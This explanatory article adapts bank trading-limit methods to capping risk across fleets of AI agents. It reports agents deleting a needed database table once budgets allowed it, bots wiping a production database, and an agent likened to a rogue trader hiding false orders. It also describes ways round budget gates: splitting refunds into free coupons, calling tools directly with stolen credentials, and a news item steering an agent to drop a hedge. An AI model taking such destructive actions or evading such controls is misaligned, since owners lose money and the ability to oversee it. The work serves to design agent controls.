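# Splitting and enforcing a shared risk budget across many AI agents, with lessons from bank trading limits

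## Trading limits in banks and the same problem with AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps. It may place an order, send a message or change a database without a person approving each step. An organisation's fleet is all the agents that act for it in parallel. The fleet's risk budget is the total harm or exposure that the organisation will accept from them over a stated period, and an allowance is the part of that budget given to one agent or group of agents. Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because many people at a bank can each lose its money, and all their losses fall on the same balance sheet.

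A company might have fifty purchasing agents, each allowed up to $50,000 of outstanding orders, while its owner tolerates $250,000 of exposure in total. Exposure means the loss that could follow from what the agents have already done or have approval to do. Five agents at their caps use up the whole $250,000, and all fifty could reach $2.5 million, ten times what the owner meant to risk. Checking each agent against its own cap would not reveal the problem, because no agent has exceeded its cap.

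An equal split would cap each agent at $5,000 and keep their total spending within the shared budget. But no agent could then buy a $20,000 machine, even on a day when the other forty-nine have nothing to buy. The owner wants to give each agent a loose cap while holding their combined spending to a tight one. That requires a running total of every agent's orders, which no single agent can keep.

### From the board's appetite to one trader's limit

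In a bank, a limit is the most risk, by a stated measure, that a trader, desk or division may hold. Much of the vocabulary for setting limits comes from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of financial regulators. A bank's risk capacity is the most risk it could take with its present resources before it broke its regulatory requirements or its obligations to depositors and others. Its risk appetite is how much of that capacity it is willing to use. Risk limits divide the appetite among business lines, legal entities and kinds of risk. The directors develop the written statement of appetite with the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer, and then approve it. Those three officers turn it into constraints for each business.

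In a hypothetical bank, the directors decide that trading should lose no more than $60 million on 99 days out of 100. The officers pass that limit to the trading division. The head of the division gives $12 million of it to government bonds and the rest to other asset classes, and the head of government bonds gives $4 million to the desk that trades long-dated bonds. The head trader then gives each trader a mandate that lists permitted instruments and sets a maximum position, say $30 million of bonds. The traders' limits are therefore on position size rather than likely loss. A trader can read a position off a screen, whereas the desk's likely loss depends on what everyone else at the desk holds.

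*Cross-Asset Limit Allocation of Trading Desks* (Bräuning, Du and Stein, 2026) describes real banks passing limits down in the same way, from bank to trading unit to asset class to desk. It uses daily supervisory data on 1,114 desks at 16 banks from 2016 to 2023. Factors common to a whole bank in a given month account for about a third of the variation in changes to desk limits, as one would expect if the limits come from above. A desk cannot raise its own limit, because changes need a manager's approval.

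### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

The $60 million in the example of the invented bank is a value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that the bank will not exceed with a stated probability over a stated period. If L is the loss over that period, the VaR at level α is the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1 − α share of cases.

Two invented desks, each with 100 equally likely days, illustrate the difference. The table lists each desk's six worst days. On the other 94, each desk either makes money or loses less than $100,000.

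| Day, ranked by loss | Desk A | Desk B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | $135,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 2nd worst | $125,000 | $500,000 |
| 3rd worst | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| 4th worst | $112,000 | $150,000 |
| 5th worst | $108,000 | $110,000 |
| 6th worst | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **95% VaR** | **$100,000** | **$100,000** |
| **95% expected shortfall** | **$120,000** | **$600,000** |

Both desks lose $100,000 or less on 95 days out of 100, so they have the same VaR and would use the same amount of a VaR limit. But Desk B can lose twenty times that amount in a day. Expected shortfall reflects this larger loss because it averages the five worst days. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1999), which regulates national banks in the United States, warned banks that VaR does not cap losses beyond the chosen probability, and called stress testing critical for that reason.

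*Management's discussion and analysis*, in JPMorgan Chase's 2025 annual filing, describes a one-day VaR at roughly the 95% level, which the bank uses to monitor limits across its businesses. The bank calculates it by historical simulation, applying the market movements of the previous 12 months to its current positions to get a range of gains and losses. At that level, losses should exceed the VaR on about 13 of the year's 259 days. Losses measured without fees or new trades made during the day exceeded it on 12. The method assumes that the immediate future will resemble the past year, and it needs a year of price data.

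Unlike the purchasing agents' orders, the VaRs of separate businesses also cannot simply be added to get the total. The investment bank's average VaR in 2025 was $35 million for fixed income, $9 million for foreign exchange, $17 million for equities and $24 million for commodities and other risks. These figures sum to $85 million, but the average VaR for all of them together was $34 million, because the separate businesses seldom have their worst days at the same time. JPMorgan Chase calls the $51 million difference a diversification benefit. The owner of fifty purchasing agents could claim a similar benefit only with evidence that the agents do not place their bad orders at the same time.

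### Kinds of limit

Banks rarely rely on one measure. The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, part of a manual for bank examiners, covers most of the common types. The text dates from February 1998, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Policy and Guidance Topics* still lists the market-risk section.

Position limits cap the amount that a trader holds. A gross limit applies separately to the long position (what the trader owns) or the short position (what the trader has sold without owning). A net limit lets opposite positions offset each other and caps only the difference. A trader who is long $100 million of one bond and short $95 million of a similar one has a net position of $5 million. If the prices of the two bonds drift apart, the loss can be far larger than would be expected from a $5 million position. The Federal Reserve advises banks to use both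 kinds of limit.

A loss limit, or stop-loss, applies to a trader's cumulative loss over a day, a week or a month. When a trader reaches it, senior managers have to step in to hedge or sell the position, but the bank has already lost the money. VaR limits and stress limits apply to possible future losses. A VaR limit caps the estimated loss at a chosen probability, and a stress limit caps the loss in a named scenario, such as a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates, however unlikely that scenario is.

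Banks also distinguish soft limits, which trigger a warning or a conversation when passed, from hard limits, which traders can usually exceed if they get permission first. Some banks set an advisory level at 75% of the full limit. For the company with the fifty agents, that would be $187,500, and the fourth agent to reach its cap would trigger the warning. The Federal Reserve accepts that "limits need not be absolute", but it wants traders to get at least oral approval from a senior manager outside the trading area before they exceed one, and it wants the bank to keep a written record of the approval.

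There is decent evidence that traders take such limits seriously. In *Risk-Averse Dealers in a Risk-Free Market*, Li, Petrasek and Tian found that US dealers' Treasury desks become more inclined to cut their positions as they get closer to their VaR limits. They take this as a sign that a breach has bad consequences for the trader. A purchasing agent has no bonus or job to lose, so unless its designers make it slow down near its cap, it may well place its last permitted order as readily as its first.

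### Who trades, who measures and who confirms

A trading limit depends on an accurate record of what counts against it, so banks split the work on each trade among people who do not report to one another. Traders, in the front office, make the deal. The back office checks the trade ticket, sends a confirmation to the counterparty (the other side of the trade), compares it with the confirmation that comes back, enters the trade in the books and handles payment. A risk-management function with its own reporting line measures exposure against the limits and reports to senior management. Traders also keep a running tally of their positions and profits, but the Federal Reserve does not want banks to base official reports on it.

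The manual describes a fraud that shows why incoming confirmations should go to a separate department. A trader agrees a contract, sends the original confirmation to the counterparty and destroys every copy. When the counterparty's own confirmation arrives, addressed to the trader, the trader destroys that too. The bank now has a position that nobody else at the bank knows about. Later the trader closes it with an opposite trade, writes a ticket for the first contract and hands in both tickets together, so the books show no open position. A separate department that received the counterparty's confirmation would find a contract with no matching ticket. For the same reason, the people who make trades should not sign confirmations, reconcile records or control the payments that cover losses on open contracts.

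Someone also has to decide which trades count toward which limit. The Basel Committee's *Definition of trading desk* settles this for banks that follow the committee's international standards for bank supervision. Under the committee's capital rules, supervisors approve a bank's risk models desk by desk. In the version of the definition that took effect in January 2023, a desk is a group of traders or trading accounts with a well-defined strategy and a clear risk-management structure. It has one head trader, or two if their responsibilities are clearly separate or one oversees the other. Each trading account belongs to a single desk, and so does each trader unless the bank can justify an exception to its supervisor. The desk must have defined limits, which senior management reviews at least once a year, and each trader must have a defined mandate.

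The Basel Committee requires the desk to produce profit-and-loss reports and risk reports, with its VaR or expected shortfall in the latter, at least once a week. The bank must also have a daily limit report that shows the desk's exposures, any breaches (use beyond the limit) and what people did about them. Banks that trade actively within the day must also report their use of intraday limits.

### Putting agents in the traders' place

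Most of the parts of this system have a counterpart in a fleet, though some fit better than others.

| In a bank | In a fleet | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | Agent | Many agents may be copies of one model, with the same defects |
| Trade | Action, such as a payment, a deletion or a disclosure | A trader can usually close a position at some price; nobody can take back a disclosure |
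| Exchange or counterparty | Tool or payment system that carries out the action | A counterparty sends its own confirmation; many tools do not |
| Trading desk | Group of agents with one task and one allowance | An operator can add a hundred agents in the time it takes to hire one trader |
| Board's risk appetite | Risk budget | The harm may have no market price |
| Back office and risk management | A ledger (a shared record of spending) and checks, both outside the agents | The bank's version relies on people with separate bosses |

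A fleet of agents can easily break the Basel rule that each account belongs to one desk. If ten agents pay suppliers through one shared login, the payment system records one buyer, and nobody can tell afterwards whose allowance the money came from. The timing of reports fits agents even less well. A daily limit report may be enough for a desk that makes a few dozen trades, but fifty agents could spend $2.5 million between one report and the next. The intraday rules come closer, but they require the bank only to report a breach, not to block the trade.

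In an essay that O'Reilly republished, Q McCallum compares AI agents to rogue traders, who hide their losses while betting more to win the money back. McCallum calls this danger Rogue Operator Threat. In both cases, a firm lets an operator act alone with too little oversight, and the damage grows until an outside event exposes it. For example, an agent might enter false sales orders that nobody notices until an investor checks the records against reality. McCallum expects agents to cause more trouble overall than rogue traders have, because rogue traders work only in investment banks and agents will work almost everywhere. McCallum argues by analogy and gives no data on how often agents behave this way, but does mention bots that have deleted emails and wiped a production database.

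The remedies McCallum draws from trading floors include narrow authority, people who cross-check the agent's work, and human approval once an agent places more than ten orders an hour. These are sensible controls on one operator. They do less to control the fifty purchasing agents, none of which is rogue, because at ten orders an hour each they could together place 500 an hour without anyone's approval. Banks need limits for honest traders as well as dishonest ones. An organisation that borrows banks' methods has to test each step, beginning with how it measures risk. A bank can estimate tomorrow's loss on a bond from a year of prices, but nobody has comparable data for estimating the loss from a wiped database.

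## Choosing what to measure and setting the total

A risk budget needs a unit before it can have a size. The unit determines the charge for each action, the amount deducted from an agent's allowance. If the unit measures risk poorly, a fleet can stay within its budget and still run up losses that nobody agreed to.

### Five ways to count

The simplest approach is to count actions, for example by allowing fifty orders a day whatever they contain. Software can count actions without judging them, but a $20 order then uses as much of the budget as a $20,000 one. Measuring orders by face value fixes that but ignores whether the organisation could get its money back. A third option is to measure the unrecovered loss, which is what the organisation would still be out of pocket after cancelling, returning, reselling or restoring whatever it could. For harms with no obvious price, the organisation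 can budget the probability of a serious incident or keep several budgets, each in its own unit.

Suppose an agent handles three orders for the same $20,000 machine. It drafts the first but cancels it before sending. It places the second with a supplier who gives refunds for 30 days, minus a $1,000 restocking fee. For the third, it signs a contract with no right to cancel, and the company could resell the machine for only $6,000. The prices and the probabilities in the table are invented.

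| Unit | Cancelled draft | Refundable order | Signed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Face value | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Unrecovered loss if the purchase was a mistake | $0 | $1,000 | $14,000 |
| Chance of losing more than $10,000 | 0 | 0.2% | 2% |

A $250,000 budget allows twelve of these orders if measured by face value, and unsent drafts count towards the twelve. If measured by unrecovered loss, which is much closer to what the owner cares about, it allows 250 refundable orders or 17 signed contracts. But this measure takes more work, because the $1,000 charge is right only while the refund is available. On day 31 the charge should rise to $14,000, unless someone has confirmed by then that the company wants the machine.

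The probability row counts a $10,001 loss and a $10 million loss as one incident each, so it needs a separate cap on how bad a single incident can be.

Dollars also cannot measure every risk. If the company put a dollar price on exposing a customer's medical record and kept one combined budget, its agents could use unspent purchasing budget to expose records. It could instead keep separate budgets for dollars and records exposed, and require any action that risks both to fit within both. For a harm the company will not accept at all, the budget is zero and a person decides each case.

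### The Actuarial Action Interface

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sets out a detailed method for pricing agents' actions, using ideas from insurance. Its Actuarial Action Interface is software that sits between an agent and its tools. The agent can only propose actions, and the interface prices each one and allows it if the price fits within the remaining budget. Chen calls this price a reserve, and it is the amount charged against the budget.

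Every action falls into one of seven classes. Each class has a fixed safe default that applies if the budget cannot cover the action.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | List the tables in a database | Carry it out, no charge |
| Additive write | Add a row | Carry it out, no charge |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a set cap | Carry it out, no charge |
| Modifying write | Change an existing row | Record what would have changed |
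| Destructive | Delete a table | Log the proposed deletion |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
| External commitment | Email a customer, book a flight | Hand it to a person |

The interface assigns the class from the tool's declared properties, never from the agent's description. An action that fits several classes goes into the one hardest to undo, so the signed $20,000 contract is an external commitment even though it is also a large payment. The payment cap stays fixed regardless of how much budget remains. Otherwise, an agent with a large budget could have its large refunds treated as small ones.

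A charged action then goes through three steps:

1. **Quote.** The interface turns the proposal into a standard form and estimates how much more the action could lose than its safe default would. It adds a margin for error. For the contract that might be $14,000 plus $2,000. Nothing has happened yet, and the budget has not changed.
2. **Bind.** If $16,000 fits, the ledger sets it aside in one indivisible step, so that two agents cannot spend the same money, and the interface issues a signed permit for that exact action. If it does not fit, the safe default applies.
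3. **Commit.** The tool accepts the permit only if the action, the rules and the data behind the quote are all unchanged. If anything has moved, the interface must quote again or fall back on the safe default.

When the interface can't parse a proposal, it finds up to five valid actions that might have been intended and records the failure at the highest risk charge among them. An action's full charge also continues to count against the budget if the action turns out to be harmless.

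This caution lets Chen prove a guarantee. Let c_s be the charge for action s, L_s the extra loss it causes, and α_s the chance that the charge proves too small, given everything that came before. If the α_s add up to no more than α, then with probability at least 1 − α the running total of losses never exceeds the running total of charges. The proof uses a union bound. The chance that at least one charge proves too small is at most the sum of the separate chances, even when the failures are linked, as they may be in a fleet.

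The condition is hard to meet. With α at 5% spread evenly over 1,000 actions, each charge must be large enough 99.995% of the time. A company would expect one shortfall in 20,000 comparable actions, so it would need at least that many on record to have much idea whether its charges were right. Chen had not yet tested the condition on fresh data and left that for a later version of the software.

Agents can also use the free classes to give away large sums without using the budget. In Chen's stress tests, a $500 refund carried a charge of 675 units, so the interface blocked it under a budget of 500. Ten $50 coupons gave away the same amount and used none of the budget. Chen's repair tracks E, the total paid to one customer over a rolling period, and charges 1.5 × (E − 50) units when E exceeds $50. It also calculates the charge for a split payment as a whole before any part goes out. This closes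 the gap for one customer, but under this formula agents could still send a $50 coupon to each of 10,000 customers, giving away $500,000 without using any of the budget. A fleet would need a further total across customers.

### What the interface's tests found

Chen ran the interface in four settings and recorded the smallest budget at which it allowed half of the authority the agents requested. In most settings, that share was weighted by the class and size of each action.

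| Setting | Source of the proposed actions | Budget needed to release half |
|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | Simulator with 5 scenarios | 289 |
| Online retail | 30 published agent runs | 576 |
| Airline bookings | 30 published agent runs | 1,014 |
| Database changes | 360 replayed agent runs | 6,457 |

The database tasks needed a budget 22 times as large as the refunds did. Chen attributes the ranking to irreversibility: the refund simulator has a payment cap, a booking takes a third party to undo, and a deleted table is gone unless someone kept a backup. That is plausible, but the size of the gap depends on loss figures Chen chose, and there were only five refund scenarios. The paper is also inconsistent about the database figure, which is above 8,000 in one passage. A safer conclusion is that a budget that works for one kind of task may be useless for another. A budget of 1,000 released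 everything in the refund simulator but would not have covered one deleted table.

The database runs also show how losses rise when the total is too high. No agent deleted a table at budgets up to 6,250. At 6,500, the budget was large enough to allow a deletion, agents deleted a table in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. With no controls, the average loss was about $1,075.

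For the live test, Chen gave three models (gpt-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-5.4-mini) two clean-up jobs on a real database, one involving a table that looked unused but was still needed. With a budget of 500, the agents caused no loss in any of 30 runs. Without controls, they caused losses of $1,350 a run on one job and $700 a run on the other. However, the harmful actions were priced at more than ten times the budget, so the interface was bound to refuse them as long as it classified them correctly. The test therefore shows that the gate works but provides little evidence about whether the prices are right.

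The models differed more in how they responded to the gate. After a first refusal on the table job, gpt-5.4-mini proposed another 2.0 charged actions on average and gpt-4.1-mini proposed 1.0. On the other job the order reversed, with 1.2 for gpt-5.4-mini and 2.4 for gpt-4.1-mini. When Chen raised the budget to 6,500, both GPT models deleted the needed table in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two. Five runs for each combination are too few to rank the models. The interface also offers no protection if an agent obtains a tool's credentials and calls the tool directly.

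### Units that miss the largest losses

Trading offers a clear example of a unit that fails to measure risk. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike. The seller must buy those shares if the buyer chooses to sell, even if they have become worthless. Sellers often limit their possible loss by buying a second put with a lower strike.

*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sells a put with a strike of $100, buys one with a strike of $95, and collects $1 a share for the pair. The most it can lose is (5 − 1) × 100 = $400. If it leaves out the second put, the most it can lose is (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900, about 25 times as much. A cap of one contract permits both positions. The seller of a call option, which gives the right to buy, can lose an unlimited amount because a share price has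 no upper limit.

An attacker could cause this without lying. The protective put usually expires worthless, so a news item describing it as a drag on returns is accurate, and an agent that reads the item may drop the put.

Wang and Saxena scored 26 options-trading systems built for AI agents, including the agent interfaces of eight brokers. Thirteen could reach an unbounded loss, including four that enforced a cap on order size outside the model. Of the 22 systems that could place orders, only four calculated the maximum loss and enforced a limit on it before the trade. The scores come from public code and documents, so they may miss private safeguards, and Wang and Saxena picked nine of the 26 systems for variety of design. The arithmetic of the missing put does not depend on the sample. They recommend that brokers calculate the maximum loss for the whole order and for each part of it, then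 reject any order without a finite maximum. This amounts to charging by unrecovered loss, which is unusually easy to calculate for options.

Value-at-risk and expected shortfall, which measure losses rather than contracts, can also fail. In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong and Brigo (2017) considered a trader for whom each further dollar of loss matters less than the one before. This attitude can be rational. In *The danger of ignoring trader behaviour in risk management*, Brigo told Risk.net that a trader who has already lost their job and reputation "has nothing else to lose", however much more the bank loses.

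Such a trader likes bets that nearly always make a small profit and very rarely make a huge loss. Each bet in this table of invented examples gains $1 million unless the rare loss occurs.

| Chance of the rare loss | Size of the rare loss | 99% expected shortfall | Average squared loss ($ million squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $19 million | $1 million | 0.36 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $199 million | $1 million | 3.96 |
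| 1 in 100,000 | $1,999 million | $1 million | 39.96 |

All three use the same amount of an expected shortfall limit. In the first, the worst 1% of cases contains a 0.1% chance of losing $19 million and a 0.9% chance of gaining $1 million, which averages to a loss of $1 million. The 99% VaR also misses the possible $19 million loss, since the trader makes money in more than 99% of cases. Armstrong and Brigo proved that, under their assumptions, this trader can do as well with an expected shortfall limit as with no limit. The result also covers VaR limits, which are weaker still.

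The assumptions are strong. The trader can buy any payoff that depends on the final share price, in any quantity, at a fixed price. The rarer a loss is, the more the market pays, relative to the true odds, for taking it on. The bank applies its limit only once, to the final outcome. The standard Black–Scholes model of option prices satisfies the first two assumptions as long as the share's expected return differs from the interest rate, but real markets have limited depth.

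In *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, Armstrong and Brigo (2019) dropped the assumption that every payoff is for sale and looked at options on the S&P 500 share index. Whether an expected shortfall limit worked depended heavily on the probability model behind it. The limit failed under some reasonable models with frequent extreme moves, but if returns follow a normal distribution, a 99% limit works in any realistic market. They trace the failure to the fact that doubling a position doubles its measured risk, so a bet with a measured risk of zero still measures zero at a thousand times the size.

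*The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) models a bank that checks the limit continuously. These checks can restrain a trader who deals only in shares, provided the bank measures losses over a short enough period and far enough into the tail. If those settings are wrong, lowering the limit does not help. When the checks work, they have the same effect as a cap on the position. They fail if the trader can also buy options, because the trader can switch to a new bet whenever the old one nears the limit.

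The remedy in all three papers is a measure that grows faster than the loss. One such measure is the average squared loss, shown in the last column of the table, which rises about tenfold from each bet to the next.

Real dealers seem to respond to VaR limits, as Li and colleagues found for Treasury desks, so the theorem does not describe an ordinary trader. It may describe some AI agents better. If developers train an agent on a score that deducts one point for any failed order, however large the loss, the agent has the same incentive as the trader with nothing left to lose. This is an inference from the mathematics, since none of these papers studied AI agents. It is still a good reason to count each action's worst unrecovered loss against the risk budget and to cap that loss.

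### From a tolerated loss to a number

The owner of the fifty purchasing agents tolerates $250,000 of exposure, but that limit is incomplete without a time period. If the budget refills every week, the owner could lose up to $13 million a year, so a separate annual total is also needed. Agents could also spend $250,000 just before a refill and another $250,000 just after it. A rolling seven-day window prevents this.

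Banks usually base the period on how long it would take to get out of a position. Armstrong and Brigo describe the horizon for expected shortfall as the time a bank might need to sell in a hostile market. The nearest equivalent for a fleet is the time it takes someone to notice a problem and stop the agents. If the finance team checks orders against invoices once a week, a one-hour budget covers little of what could go wrong between checks.

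The refill should also depend on how each action turned out. When the machine arrives and someone accepts it, its charge can come off the ledger. If the company has lost the money, the charge should stay until the period ends, because removing it would free up budget for another loss.

Whoever would absorb the loss should approve the total, as the directors do at a bank, rather than the team whose output depends on the agents. The same person should control the formula that calculates how much of the budget each action uses, because changing it can loosen the budget just as raising the total can. JPMorgan's limits became looser this way in 2012, when it adopted a VaR model that gave lower figures.

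The owner might start from how much the company can afford to lose. Say it could lose $400,000 in a year before it missed a payroll, and wants to keep $150,000 of that for risks unrelated to agents. That leaves a budget of $250,000 for the agents. If each charge against the budget covers the worst unrecovered loss, total losses cannot exceed $250,000 if the charges are accurate. If each charge covers only the expected loss, the budget limits only the expected total loss. For example, a signed contract with a 2% chance of losing $14,000 has an expected loss of $280, so the budget would cover 892 such contracts, with a combined worst case of about $12.5 million.

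For a harm without a price, the owner can start from a tolerated probability. Suppose the company will accept a 1% chance per year of leaking a customer file, and each email an agent sends has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. By the union bound, the agents may send a total of 10,000 emails a year. But to be 95% confident that the chance per email is no higher than one in a million, the company would need about three million similar emails without a leak. Few companies will have that many, and those that don't should assume a higher chance per email and allow fewer emails.

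### One choice or all of them together

How cautious each agent should be within the total is a separate question, and the answer can depend on the number of agents. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* explains why with the example of a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first accident, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many thoughtful people would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

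Suppose a designer must settle 100 such cases in advance, with the same choice in each. The cautious policy saves 100 people. The gamble saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Caution that looked reasonable in one case therefore saves about 50 fewer people on average across all 100. Thoma concludes that an agent acting for an individual user may need to be cautious, while agents acting for a designer or regulator should go by the average result, because doing so is almost certain to turn out better across all the cases.

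The same thing happens with money. Thoma compares these cases to a puzzle from the economist Paul Samuelson about a bet that pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails. Many people would refuse to take it once. Over 100 tosses, it makes $5,000 on average, and the chance of losing money overall is about 1 in 2,300. If fifty purchasing agents each turned down every bet of this kind, their owner would give up a nearly certain profit out of caution that only makes sense for someone who bets once.

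One reply concerns who bears the risk. Thoma grants that people reasonably differ over how much risk to take, and that it seems unfair to hold a user responsible for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cases. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes proxy agents, which represent their users and should defer to those users' attitudes to risk. The reply is weak for the purchasing company, which takes all the gains and losses, but much stronger where the harm falls on outsiders. A patient whose records an agent exposes gains nothing from the other 9,999 cases that went well.

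The other reply is that Thoma calculates as if the cases were independent, but agents that run on the same model may not be. If one coin toss settled all 100 bets, the average gain would still be $5,000, but the chance of losing $10,000 would be one in two. An owner who cannot rule that out should treat the 100 bets as a single large one and make sure the total can absorb a $10,000 loss.

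## Rules for splitting the total between agents

After setting the total risk budget, the owner has to decide how much of it each agent may use. The simplest rule is to divide it equally, which requires only the number of agents. Other rules waste less of the budget but require more information, such as how the agents' losses move together or what each agent would do with a larger share, and they can fail when that information is wrong.

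### Equal shares

Suppose the owner of 100 agents accepts a 1% chance per month that any of them causes a serious incident. Under equal shares, each agent's own chance must be no higher than 1% ÷ 100, or 0.01%. In general, a total of δ split among n agents gives each an allowance of δ/n. The union bound, which Chen's guarantee also uses, justifies this split:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

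The sum counts a month with two incidents twice, so it can overstate the true chance but never understate it.

Assuming that the agents fail independently makes each agent's share only about half a percent larger. If each has a chance p of causing an incident in a month, the chance that none of the 100 does is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 99% gives p = 1 − 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.01005%, compared with 0.01% under the union bound. The difference is small because the union bound overcounts only months with two or more incidents, and at these odds such a month comes about once in 20,000.

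At the other extreme, all 100 agents might share one fault, so that in any month either all of them fail or none do. Each agent could then have a 1% chance of failing without breaking the 1% target, so the union bound would be a hundred times too strict. The owner should still hesitate to relax the bound, because the target makes no distinction between a month with 100 incidents and a month with one.

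Equal shares require only an accurate count of the agents. If agents can create other agents and the fleet grows to 1,000, each share falls to 0.001%. The larger weakness is that shares don't depend on what the agents do. An agent that only reads invoices gets the same allowance as one that signs contracts, but leaves most of it unused.

There is a weak formal argument for equal shares. Zhenpeng Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, considers a chain of steps in which step k fails with probability at most αₖ, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The chain succeeds with probability at least (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × …, and for a fixed sum of the αₖ this product is largest when they are equal. If two steps share 1% equally, the guaranteed success rate is 99.0025%, only slightly higher than the 99.0009% from a split of 0.9% and 0.1%. Li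 adds that if one step is much harder than the others, giving it more of the budget may work better in practice, even though the guarantee gets slightly weaker.

The union bound allows any shares that add up to the total. In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) look for the best unequal shares. They want a loss level that no agent in a chain exceeds, except with probability α. Agent i gets a share αᵢ of that probability, and the method estimates the loss qᵢ that the agent exceeds with probability at most αᵢ. By the union bound, the chance that any agent exceeds the largest qᵢ is at most α. The algorithm divides α into small units and works along the chain one agent at a time. At each agent, it records the lowest loss level it can guarantee for each number of units assigned so far, which avoids trying every combination.

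In one test, eight agents took turns steering through simulated rooms, with α at 10%. Equal shares would have been 1.25% each, but the algorithm chose 1.6%, 0%, 1.0%, 2.3%, 1.9%, 1.1%, 0.7% and 1.4%. Finding these shares took 10,000 sample runs, which is easy in a simulator but expensive with real suppliers. Shabadi and Alur proved that the result is close to the best possible when the agents' losses are independent. In tests on artificial data, it stayed reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5, but the approximation broke down at a correlation of 1. Because the union bound holds at any correlation, this error makes the method too cautious rather than too risky. However, the method limits only the largest single loss, so fifty purchasing agents can still ruin their owner through moderate losses that add up.

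### Shares by contribution to total risk

Where losses add up, the owner needs to know how much each group of agents contributes to the total risk. Banks have a standard method for this, Euler allocation. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) sets out its theory.

Suppose two groups of agents have weekly results with standard deviations of 3 and 4, in thousands of dollars. The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average. If the two groups' results have no correlation, the standard deviation for the whole fleet is √(3² + 4²) = 5, not 7, because their bad weeks seldom coincide. Euler allocation divides the 5 between them with this formula:

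contribution of group i = cov(Xᵢ, X) ÷ sd(X)

Here Xᵢ is the group's result, X is the fleet's result, sd is the standard deviation and cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. With no correlation between the groups, each group's covariance with the fleet is its own standard deviation squared. The contributions are therefore 9/5 = 1.8 and 16/5 = 3.2, which sum to 5.

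The formula measures how fast total risk grows as a group grows. If the first group does 1% more of everything, the fleet's standard deviation rises by 1% of 1.8, from 5 to about 5.018. Tasche shows that if a group earns more per unit of its contribution than the fleet earns per unit of total risk, a small expansion of that group raises the fleet's earnings per unit of risk. For smooth risk measures, no other way of calculating contributions always has this property.

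A more obvious approach is to compare the fleet's risk with and without each group. Removing the first group lowers the total from 5 to 4, and removing the second lowers it to 3, so their shares are 1 and 2. That leaves 2 of the 5 unassigned. Scaling the shares up to add to 5 would assign the rest, but the shares would no longer be a reliable guide to which group should grow.

To use Euler allocation, the owner needs a loss history long enough to show how the groups move together, and a longer one if the budget uses expected shortfall, because a group's contribution is then its average loss in the fleet's worst cases. With 1,000 days of records and a 99% level, that average uses only ten days. Tasche cites research that found such estimates very unstable. Contributions to VaR are even harder to estimate because they depend on what each group lost when the fleet's loss exactly equaled its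 VaR, which may never have happened.

Groups that offset each other can also receive negative shares, as *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018) points out for expected shortfall. The same happens with standard deviations. If the correlation between the two groups were −0.9, the fleet's total would be about 1.8, with contributions of roughly −1.0 and 2.8. Nobody can give an agent an allowance of −1.0. The total also stays small only while both groups keep working as before. If the first group stopped, the fleet's risk would rise to 4. Harmful actions by agents rarely offset each other in this way, since a wrong payment, for example, doesn't restore a deleted table.

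Tasche also mentions a criticism, important for fleets, that Euler allocation does not fit the decentralised way large institutions manage risk. A group's contribution depends on what every other group is doing, so it can change even when the group's own behaviour does not. This makes Euler allocation awkward as a rule for an agent to follow, though it is useful to an owner deciding which group to cut back.

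### Why desk limits add up to more than the total

A contribution of 1.8 is also too small to use as a limit. If the two groups' standard deviations were limited to 1.8 and 3.2, the fleet's would be at most √(1.8² + 3.2²), or about 3.7, leaving about a quarter of the budget of 5 unused. To use all of it, the groups need limits of 3 and 4. Banks let desk limits sum to more than the total limit for the same reason.

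The arrangement depends on the correlation staying low. With a correlation of ρ, the total is √(3² + 4² + 2 × ρ × 3 × 4). If ρ rises from 0 to 1, the total rises from 5 to 7. Both groups are still within their limits, but the fleet is 40% over its budget of 5.

Straßberger (2006), in *Risk Limit Systems and Capital Allocation in Financial Institutions*, turns this formula round to find the limits that a given total allows. If the total is C and the second desk has a limit of C₂, the first desk's limit is

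C₁ = −ρC₂ + √(C² − (1 − ρ²)C₂²)

The table applies it with C = 5 and C₂ = 4.

| Assumed correlation | First group's limit | Total risk if the correlation turns out to be 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Only the bottom row is safe whatever happens, and it leaves part of the budget unused whenever the correlation is below 1. Straßberger concludes that a bank cannot both guarantee its total and always use it in full. Nobody knows the correlation in advance, because it depends on how markets move and on what each trader decides to buy.

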